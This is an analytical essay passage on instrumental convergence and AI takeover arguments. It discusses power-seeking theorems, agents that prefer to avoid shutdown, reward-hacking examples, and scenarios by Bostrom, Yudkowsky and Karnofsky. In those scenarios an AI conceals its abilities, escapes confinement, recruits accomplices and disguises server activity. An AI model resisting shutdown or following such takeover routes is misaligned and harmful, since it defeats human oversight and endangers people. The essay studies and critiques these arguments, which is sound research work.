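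### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate, $\gamma$, sets the weight of later rewards, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same weight as immediate rewards). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward any policy can.

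The core of the proof is a swap, which works as follows for an agent that can stay on or shut down.

1. Find a set of futures behind "stay on" that matches the futures behind "shut down" once some states have exchanged labels. In the toy model, A by itself matches D.
2. Take any reward function that makes shutting down the better choice.
3. Exchange the rewards of the matching states. The new reward function contains the same numbers in different places, and it makes staying on the better choice.
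4. Two different reward functions remain different after the exchange. Every function that favours shutting down therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so the functions that favour shutting down cannot be in the majority.

The theorem holds for the rearrangements of any reward function, so it does not assume that rewards follow a particular probability distribution. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among the rearrangements, which shutting down can never win. They apply it to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In such a model, shutdown is usually a state that the agent can never leave, but there are other states where it could settle, and most reward functions favour one of those.

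One swap guarantees a favourable result for only half the rearrangements, but a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), shows that more matching sets give a larger majority. In a small environment with three alternatives to shutdown, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, as in the toy model. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting situations, and the paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

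Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, the power of a state $s$ is the reward that an optimal agent could expect after leaving it, averaged over the reward functions $R$ that the agent might have:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbf{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward of an optimal policy that starts in $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself, because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

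Optimality does not by definition imply power-seeking. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going northeast gives it 2/3. Yet north is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because under most of them the agent can get reward more directly by going northeast. Power is useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, but gathering power may be a detour for an agent with a definite goal.

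### Theorems with components removed

An optimal policy makes no mistakes, so the theorem is about an agent that has every ability it needs in its environment. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal version of "highly intelligent agents". Someone who accepts Kelly's view could object that real systems will always have gaps in their abilities, and that we can learn nothing about them from a theorem about perfect agents.

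The same paper contains a partial answer. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 formally removes foresight, since the agent then cares only about the next state. If rewards are also independent draws from one distribution, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two directions, however many more options one of them offers.

An appendix to the paper removes the causal model. In its example, the agent starts at a fork where the left branch leads to a choice between two final outcomes and the right branch leads to a choice among three. Two of those three each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$, so an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find them. Turner and colleagues compare agents with different amounts of knowledge when rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 0.5 at the fork. An agent that knows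 everything except the two rare actions can choose the best of three outcomes, which gives it a power of 0.75. An agent that knows everything can choose the best of five, which gives it about 0.83.

The missing knowledge also changes which way the agent should go to gain power. An agent unaware of the rare actions knows how to reach two outcomes on the left and only one on the right, so it gains more power by going left, whereas a fully informed agent gains more by going right. Instrumental convergence can therefore still hold when an agent's knowledge is incomplete, but lead to different behaviour. Two systems with different gaps in their knowledge might both seek power, one by accumulating money and the other by copying itself to other computers, because each knows only some of the available routes.

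*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that contains the original theorem, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This helps answer the objection about perfect agents, but the theory has other limits. Turner and colleagues note that their environments are finite and fully visible to the agent, unlike most real ones. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power means disempowering anyone else. They also say the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

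### Gallow's weaker biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent to do if we knew nothing about its desires. The agent, Sia, is superintelligent and perfectly rational. The value she places on each complete way the world could go is random and independent of the others, with no possibility favoured in advance.

In a single decision between two acts, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. She is as likely to prefer watering a plant to seizing a power station as the reverse, because she may care about anything, including how she spends her time. This agrees with the toy model, where the agent's preference for staying on disappears if only one outcome is available afterwards.

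Gallow does find three biases. When Sia has more than two acts to choose from, the first bias favors acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to lead to one outcome, it is worth what that outcome is worth, which may be a great deal or very little. An act that could lead to any of four outcomes is worth their average, which is usually middling. Acts with a certain outcome are therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, their probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

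Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she will soon choose between $a$ and $b$, and that she could first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. Changing her desires leaves only one possible future, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If each of these three futures is equally likely to be the best, there is a two-thirds chance that the best one involves keeping her desires, even if she might value having new desires for their own sake.

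The remaining bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, she will probably wait, since today's prize is unlikely to be the best. The agent in the toy model stays on for the same reason. But Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six and otherwise gives her the same choice again. She will probably play, because many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option.

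The roulette example works because it treats surviving after one round, surviving after two rounds and so on as separate futures that Sia might value very differently. This is fair if we know nothing about her desires. It is less convincing for an agent whose goal concerns the outside world, such as curing a disease. Such an agent would care little about how many times it pulled a trigger, and every pull could end its work. Developers have obvious reasons to build agents with such goals. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that convergence follows from ignorance about goals.

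Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. The reply that a superintelligent agent would face smaller drawbacks assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is something the agent does not want. This is true of some drawbacks, such as losing a quiet life, but greater skill can reduce the time needed and the risk of failure, which matter for almost any goal that has a deadline. In the toy model, an agent with a better chance of success prefers to resist shutdown in more cases, even if its goals stay the same.

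### Power has no complete ranking either

Tarsney takes Gallow's criticism seriously but thinks it leaves something out. His model represents an agent's situation as the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others. He also assumes that the values of outcomes are drawn at random from a probability distribution that is symmetric across outcomes and rules out no pattern of values.

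In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery that another offers, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the situation with the larger set. Survival fits this description with a little idealisation, because a destroyed agent can have only the lottery that results from its doing nothing, and a surviving agent can also do nothing. Free information fits too, since the agent can ignore it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

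Gallow objected that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, then calling it useful is as trivial as calling free birthday candles useful. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, show that agents would take risks for power and that several items on Bostrom's list are special cases of power. He concedes that real options almost always involve trade-offs, so one set of lotteries will rarely contain another.

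He then proves that no measure of power can rank all situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power, shown here with four possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

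| Agent | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that accepts every outcome but one chooses X because X protects it from that outcome, while an agent that wants one particular outcome chooses Y. Ranking X and Y by how much power they give therefore cannot predict both choices.

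Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence also applies to power. The ranking of X and Y depends on weights, just as the ranking of agents P and Q depended on the weights that someone gave to three environments. Here the weights come from the agent's own goals, so we could predict its choice if we knew those goals. If we don't know them, the claim that AI systems will seek power has no definite meaning in many situations unless people say which kind of power they mean.

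The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, could do better by its own standards. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, and an agent with a real chance of obtaining it has a strong reason to try, unless its prospects are already excellent or the attempt would badly set back its goals. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may predict much less.

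An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends who are ordering a pizza and are all so deferential that each has absolute power over it, because each could get any topping by asking. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way. People presumably would not give way if an AI system tried to take control of their future.

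### Thorstad's ladder

Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the last. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is that many agents would be likely to pursue those things, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that they would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The toy model supports Goal Realization, and it supports Goal Pursuit for an agent that has one goal and can stay on without giving anything up. It is far from establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the takeover argument requires, including in Carlsmith's version, because an agent that prefers to stay on when nobody objects may not be willing to disempower everyone who might object.

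One informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit relies on training errors. Developers reward systems for things that only roughly match what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent was supposed to use keys to open chests but learned to collect the keys for their own sake. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but replies that these systems were very simple and that small errors, such as overvaluing green tea, are harmless. The takeover argument needs agents that care far too little about disempowering people. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds.

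This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such instructions, but weaker evidence about what they would do. As Häggström argued about the Go program, an agent can know that something hurts people without caring about it. Answering a hypothetical question also differs from carrying out a long task with access to real tools. Experiments can directly test how models behave in such tasks.

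Thorstad makes three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that the theorem concerns shutdown, while the takeover argument needs a reason to think that agents would try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would explain only why people could not stop such an agent once it had started. This is correct, but resistance to shutdown would be serious even without any wish for power, because switching a system off is the simplest way to deal with its other faults.

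Thorstad also shows that the theorem can yield the opposite result. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. In the toy model, replacing D with nine dreams would leave 3 of 12 outcomes behind "stay on", and the agent would prefer to stay on in only a quarter of cases. Either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but if it is right, we can learn little about behaviour by counting states.

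Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power had a similar problem, because an agent's score for lighting ten lamps depended on how someone grouped the settings. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that for goals about the outside world, all the dreams count as one outcome, because the agent can no longer influence that world in any of them. This reply seems right, and it restores the preference for staying on. But the theorem's result then depends on an assumption about what agents want, which it was supposed to avoid.

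The third objection is that the rearranged goals may not be ones the agent could easily have had. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would give him a robber's preferences, but he was never close to having them, and adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him any more likely to become a robber. If developers train an AI system reasonably well, the number of terrible goals it might have had is likewise irrelevant to how likely it was to end up with one.

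Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Tarsney adds that a takeover argument doesn't need certainty, or even a high probability, and considers an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing also assumes that training an AI gives it decent values about as reliably as raising a child does, which people who expect alignment to be difficult deny. He has nevertheless shown that they need a separate argument for their view, because counting possible goals can't establish it.

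### Goals or abilities

Someone could accept all of these objections and still believe that intelligence is a single number rather than a bundle of abilities. Gallow's Sia is perfectly rational, Tarsney's agents always maximise expected utility, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that an agent might be superintelligent. The objections concern what agents want, how many things they want, and which situations they will face.

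The same is true of two other recent criticisms. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds it examines supports dangerous convergence. The first criticism bears on stable goals, one of the four components, but it concerns what rationality requires of an agent, not the agent's abilities.

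An agent needs all four components of intelligence at once to prefer staying on, so its total score doesn't determine whether it has that preference. Critics could therefore argue that AI systems might keep improving for years while lacking some component, perhaps a good model of their own situation.

This is possible but risky to rely on, because the components are useful for ordinary work. A system that manages a building project for six months has to keep to its objective, know what causes delays, plan ahead and have the means to act. Developers who want to sell such a system will try to supply all of these, and they can do so without making it good at everything. They could still leave a gap on purpose, for example by training the system to ignore the possibility of shutdown, but they would have to check that it did not learn about shutdown from its work.

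An agent therefore needs only fairly modest abilities, well short of superintelligence, to want power. Its chance of getting power depends on how its particular strengths compare with those of the people and machines that would resist it. Tarsney's exception depends on this comparison too, because it applies only to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

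## Scenario analysis: which abilities a takeover requires

An agent that wants power has to take it from people who want to keep it. Writers who warn of takeover have described how an agent might do this using particular abilities, such as hacking and persuasion. Bostrom gave one of the fullest lists of these abilities in *Superintelligence*, which Kelly criticised for representing intelligence as a single line.

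### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6, Bostrom imagines a digital agent that wants to take control of the world and considers whether it could. He first explains why a test score wouldn't settle this. IQ is informative about people because we know what it correlates with. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in demanding jobs. But if we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that answer test questions brilliantly and do little else. Bostrom has the same doubt about newer tests that apply to machines as well as people, since we couldn't infer from even a superhuman score which practical results the system could achieve.

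He therefore lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for control. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Making itself more capable |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opponents |
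| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, swaying governments |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escaping, stealing money and computing power, hijacking infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Skilled work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

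How capable the agent must be depends on how capable everyone else is. A hacker must be better than the opposing security experts, and a manipulator must be more skilled than its targets. The standard is higher for amplification, research and productivity, where the agent must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine could therefore program better than any living person and still lack the amplification superpower, because the world's programmers, using AI tools, might together outdo it.

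Bostrom thinks that a full superintelligence would have all six abilities. He is unsure whether a system could have some of them without the others for long. One of his examples is an engineering AI that designs molecular machines from a rough description and is useless at everything else. But he doubts this example, because such a system might need a wide range of abilities to interpret requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

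In his takeover scenario, the AI uses the superpowers in sequence. Researchers build a system that can improve itself, and it eventually becomes better at AI design than they are. It uses this skill to acquire the other five. It then makes a plan and conceals its abilities, gets out of its confinement by hacking or persuasion, and earns or steals what it needs. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it attacks with a weapon it has designed, or builds over the places where people live.

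Which abilities a takeover requires depends largely on whether one skill can produce the rest. Bostrom says that a system good enough at improving intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". It might start out good at mathematics and bad with people, then develop the social skills it lacked. Skill at strategy could have a similar effect. A system that was brilliant at strategy but had no talent for AI research could get human researchers to choose to work on it next.

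These conversions take time, which matters when an agent has opponents. Bostrom argues that a united and patient civilisation with no rivals would need very little ability to end up in control of a large part of the universe, because it could take its time acquiring whatever it lacked. Humanity today would qualify if it were united and patient, and he suggests one could even argue the same of people with stone axes and fire. For an agent with opponents, a gap in its abilities is dangerous if one of them can exploit it before the agent closes it.

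The book also includes a scenario by Yudkowsky that needs only one superpower. An AI works out how to design proteins with chosen functions, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories and finds someone willing to mix what arrives. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom points out that only the technology has to be superhuman. People persuade strangers to follow simple instructions every day, and a human thought of the plan. A system with very uneven abilities could therefore carry it out if the technology worked as described. But nobody has built such a machine, and Kelly's point that experiments take time, however clever the experimenter, applies directly to developing one.

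### Carlsmith's three properties

The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) depends even less on the word "intelligence". Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he invites anyone who dislikes the word to substitute the list. He agrees that intelligence in this sense is "highly multi-dimensional" but doesn't think this prevents comparison, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions.

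His six premises concern systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
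- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. MuZero, a program that learns to play chess, Go and video games by building its own model of each, is an agentic planner, but its model covers nothing outside the game. A language model that writes a good business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't use the plan to choose actions that serve an objective of its own. Strategic awareness requires a system to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and to use that prediction when it plans.

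Agentic planning and strategic awareness correspond roughly to the foresight and causal model that gave the agent in the toy model a reason to stay switched on. Advanced capability determines whether people need to worry about the agent having that reason.

Each of the six premises assumes the earlier ones. The first is that building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable by 2070. The fourth is that some of these systems seek power with high-impact results, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, and the fifth is that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

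In 2021 he gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which implies about 8% for the other five premises together, given the first. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

The definition of advanced capability is lenient enough that a system better than the best human hackers but mediocre at everything else would satisfy it. Carlsmith says he deliberately included systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers, and that he has never heard of a threshold of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

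This leniency makes the first premise easier to accept and the fifth harder. An AI that is superb at hacking but has no other strengths might do a trillion dollars of damage and then lose, because people can disconnect machines and guard them with other machines. The objection that intelligence is a bundle of abilities is therefore a reason to lower the probability of the fifth premise, but it doesn't make Carlsmith's argument meaningless. It is hard to say how much lower the probability should be, partly because the premise covers the combined effects of many systems, and one system's strengths might make up for another's weaknesses.

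### One weak skill

An invented example shows how much a single weakness could matter. Suppose that a takeover plan uses each of Bostrom's six skills once, that every step has to succeed, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The system has a 95% chance at five of the steps and a 10% chance at the one that requires social manipulation. Its chance of completing the plan is

$$0.95^5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.08$$

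Now suppose that the system can get around the weak step. It might pay someone more charming to do the persuading, or find a plan that needs less of it. If this works 80% of the time, the result is

$$0.95^5 \times 0.8 \approx 0.62$$

| System | Average over the six steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.95, one at 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Five steps at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
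| All six steps at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Five steps at 0.95, weak step replaced at 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A system's average skill is a poor guide to its chance of success. The system with six middling skills has a lower average than the one with five excellent skills and one bad one, but it is more than twice as likely to succeed. Perfecting the five excellent skills would hardly help the second system. The result doesn't depend much on assuming that the steps are independent, because a plan that needs every step can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, which here has a chance of 0.1.

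The outcome depends mainly on whether something else can substitute for the missing skill. Money can substitute for many skills, since people work for clients they have never met. But the system would need to get the money first, and the people it hired might work out what they were helping with.

Persistence can also replace skill. Bostrom thinks one pliable accomplice might be enough to give an AI its first means of acting physically. If each person it approaches has only a 1% chance of agreeing, it has about a 95% chance of finding an accomplice by the time it has asked 300 people. But suppose 5% of those it approaches would report it, and the first report ends its search. Its chance of success is then at most one in six, however many people it asks.

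The same is true of repeating the whole plan. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, would give about a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. But people who survived the first attempt would presumably take precautions before the second.

An opponent can also make a strong skill worthless. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant worried that an AI good only at trading shares might gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before allowing this, and would make anyone who wanted shares turn up in person to prove they weren't a robot. This is Kasparov's kick applied to a financial system. It works only if people notice in time and are willing to give up electronic trading, which would be expensive.

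*The Problem*, an essay that warns about superintelligence, predicts that AI systems' weak skills will be temporary. According to the essay, weak systems will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If so, the calculation describes a stage of development, and the length of that stage matters. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that wildly superhuman systems will arrive in a very different world if systems about as good as people at broad skills such as software engineering and computer security exist for several years first. People might by then have used the earlier systems to repair software and watch for suspicious behaviour, but they might also have come to rely on them for nearly everything.

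### Abilities without an agent

The scenarios so far have involved a single agent with all the abilities. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that advanced AI need not be like this. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems, and today's AI as a pool of such resources. One model proves theorems, another designs proteins and a third interprets images for a vehicle's controls. Developers can copy, combine and replace these models one at a time. Drexler sees no sign that they will merge into a single entity, and attributes the habit of talking about "the AI" to our tendency to imagine machines as people.

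He also divides intelligence into learning and doing. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, though they can do little. An adult with amnesia that prevents new memories may have great expertise but learn nothing. People normally combine the two, but AI developers can separate them by training a system on data they have selected and testing it before they put it to work.

This distinction matters for the weak step in the calculation because Bostrom's agent makes up for missing skills by learning them. If developers control all the learning, a deployed system that is bad at persuasion will stay bad at it until they train a better version, though it could still hire someone persuasive.

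The protection is weaker if AI systems do the training. Drexler accepts that they are taking over more of the tasks in AI research, and he regards this as ordinary automation because no system is improving its own "self". Even if that description is right, a system that writes training code and selects data for its successors has some influence on what they learn, so the separation would last only as long as people could check its work.

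Carlsmith's definitions already allow for a pool of services, because advanced capabilities and agentic planning can both come from many smaller systems working together, even if none of those systems plans anything. A company can similarly pursue an objective that few of its employees think about. Drexler's pool, like the team of specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues proposed, is reassuring only if nothing joins the services together in pursuit of a goal. A person could join them, which might be very dangerous, but the resulting power would belong to a human being.

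Whether anyone will build unified agents depends partly on economics. Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible and will create security problems, but considers their added value "surprisingly small", because other arrangements are just as capable and easier to manage. The writer Gwern Branwen argued the opposite in a 2016 essay. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read and act on its advice, so a competitor who lets the system act will be faster. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn more from the same resources. On this view, competition leads developers to turn tools into agents even if everybody would be safer with tools.

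Carlsmith saw incentives both for and against building AI systems that plan as agents. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require agentic planning, specialised systems are often more efficient, and fear of the risks might discourage developers. But many valuable tasks benefit from planning, and training a planner might be the most efficient way to get good performance.

Since then, developers have worked hard on agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it. They add that systems trained to be more effective tend to become more driven, whatever their engineers intended. Gwern's prediction has been more accurate than Drexler's, at least about the demand for agents.

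Gwern's claim about learning is less well supported. Language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and developers later add the training and software that let them act. If the predictor continues to do most of the intellectual work, the part that makes the system an agent may be fairly small, and people could monitor or remove it more easily. But even a small part is enough to connect the services in Drexler's pool to a goal.

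### Many copies at human level

Bostrom's scenario requires an agent that is more capable than the rest of civilisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that a takeover would require much less. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes AI systems that can do roughly anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but are no cleverer than that. He also assumes that these systems coordinate in trying to overthrow humanity, and defers explaining why they would.

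Karnofsky's argument depends on models being far more expensive to train than to run. Training is a one-off expense, and the same computers can then run copies of the model. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever created the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

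Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a newer figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. A million such instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though Amodei acknowledges that they would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people's software.

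Karnofsky considers the objection that people could switch the computers off. He thinks the copies would avoid open conflict until they had somewhere safe to operate. They might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. If AI systems already ran much of the economy, including robots and weapons, they would need to acquire even less. He compares them to a country's population before a revolution, which avoids doomed attacks and waits for a chance to act together.

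Some people hope that rival companies and governments would keep one another's systems in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the systems are willing to cooperate against people. This is true, but it depends heavily on the assumption that they would cooperate. Bostrom describes why cooperation is difficult for human conspirators. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can exclude the other twenty-five, and so on, so everyone has a reason to respect the existing rules. He thinks a single unified agent would not have this problem. Copies of one model with the same goals might behave like a single agent. Systems from different companies, each with its own goals, would be more like the hundred conspirators.

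Having many copies of a system doesn't remove the need for breadth either. Karnofsky lowers the level of ability that a takeover requires, but he still assumes a system that can do nearly every kind of remote work. Every copy would share any serious gap in the system's abilities. If the system planned badly over long periods, all hundred million copies might do the same, and a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. A human population of that size contains people with very different talents, who can make up for one another's weaknesses.

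It might also be hard to keep the hundreds of millions of new workers usefully employed. Nobody has ever had to find work for so many in a year, and outside fields such as software they might spend much of their time waiting for laboratories, factories and permits. This would slow the growth of their wealth, but it wouldn't by itself make them safe. Even a small fraction of them would outnumber the world's computer security staff, and the calculation about weak skills suggests that a system with no serious gaps needs to be only fairly good at each step.

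### Whether intelligence brings power

All these scenarios assume that cognitive ability can be turned into power. Bostrom supports this with human history, arguing that our species owes its dominant position to mental faculties slightly better than those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that Bostrom ignores the much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared, which had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis suggests that an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison.

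Carlsmith makes a similar point, though he takes the risk seriously. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A single uneducated human might well do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People have a store of knowledge built up over generations, which chimpanzees lack. One member of the reading group asked why we should credit general intelligence for this when a specific improvement in storing and passing on information would explain it. If that is right, human dominance came from one component of the bundle. This would weaken any argument that relies on general intelligence as such, but it would not be very reassuring about machines, which can copy their knowledge in full.

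Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to steer outcomes in many domains. This makes it true by definition that a more intelligent agent is better at getting its way, so the claim needs no evidence from apes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes running into a problem with this kind of definition in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, published in May 2026. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same definition, nobody in history was more intelligent than Stalin.

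Stalin is a weaker counterexample than he seems. Yudkowsky's definition divides by resources, and Stalin commanded the resources of a state. This is only part of the answer, because he was born poor and had to acquire the state first. But many ambitious people compete for power in any generation and somebody ends up with it, so one such success is weak evidence of how the same person would have done elsewhere. Legg and Hutter average performance over many environments for this reason.

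Patel's more serious point is that AI progress doesn't show that systems are gaining the kind of intelligence that brings power. AI systems are getting better because companies train them on economically valuable tasks such as coding. If "intelligence" means skill at abstract reasoning, this is clearly progress in intelligence, but physicists don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate more weakly with this skill than with height. If "intelligence" means the ability to get one's way, power follows automatically, but success at coding no longer shows that the systems are becoming more intelligent. An argument that uses the first meaning to describe progress and the second to describe the danger makes the kind of mistake that Müller and Cannon alleged.

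Carlsmith avoids the mistake by refusing to define intelligence as "optimization power" and by naming the tasks he has in mind. Whether excellence at hacking, persuasion or military strategy brings power is then a factual question, and he notes that the answer may change dramatically as society and technology change. Bostrom's list has the same advantage. Their approach is more honest but less simple, because neither writer can infer a takeover from a definition.

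Patel has his own account of where power comes from. It depends on having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and no amount of clever scheming would be a substitute. Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ has only a modest correlation with income, while a nation's average IQ has a strong correlation with its success. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. (The national correlation may partly run the other way, since rich countries can afford better schools.)

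Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms that outcompete everyone else by normal commercial means, rather than a single AI that outthinks the world. This is close to Karnofsky's population of copies, and it isn't especially comforting. Patel doesn't deny that AI systems could seek power, and says that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. One reader of the essay went further, arguing that one AI could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies, while people have to combine the talents of many individuals because few are good at everything. That is possible, but it assumes that training will produce the politician's skills as well as the physicist's.

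The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that power is the right subject. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes their explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat Kelly's objection to a single scale, then argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained a great deal of this power through technology, so on this view machines have to be compared with people who use machines.

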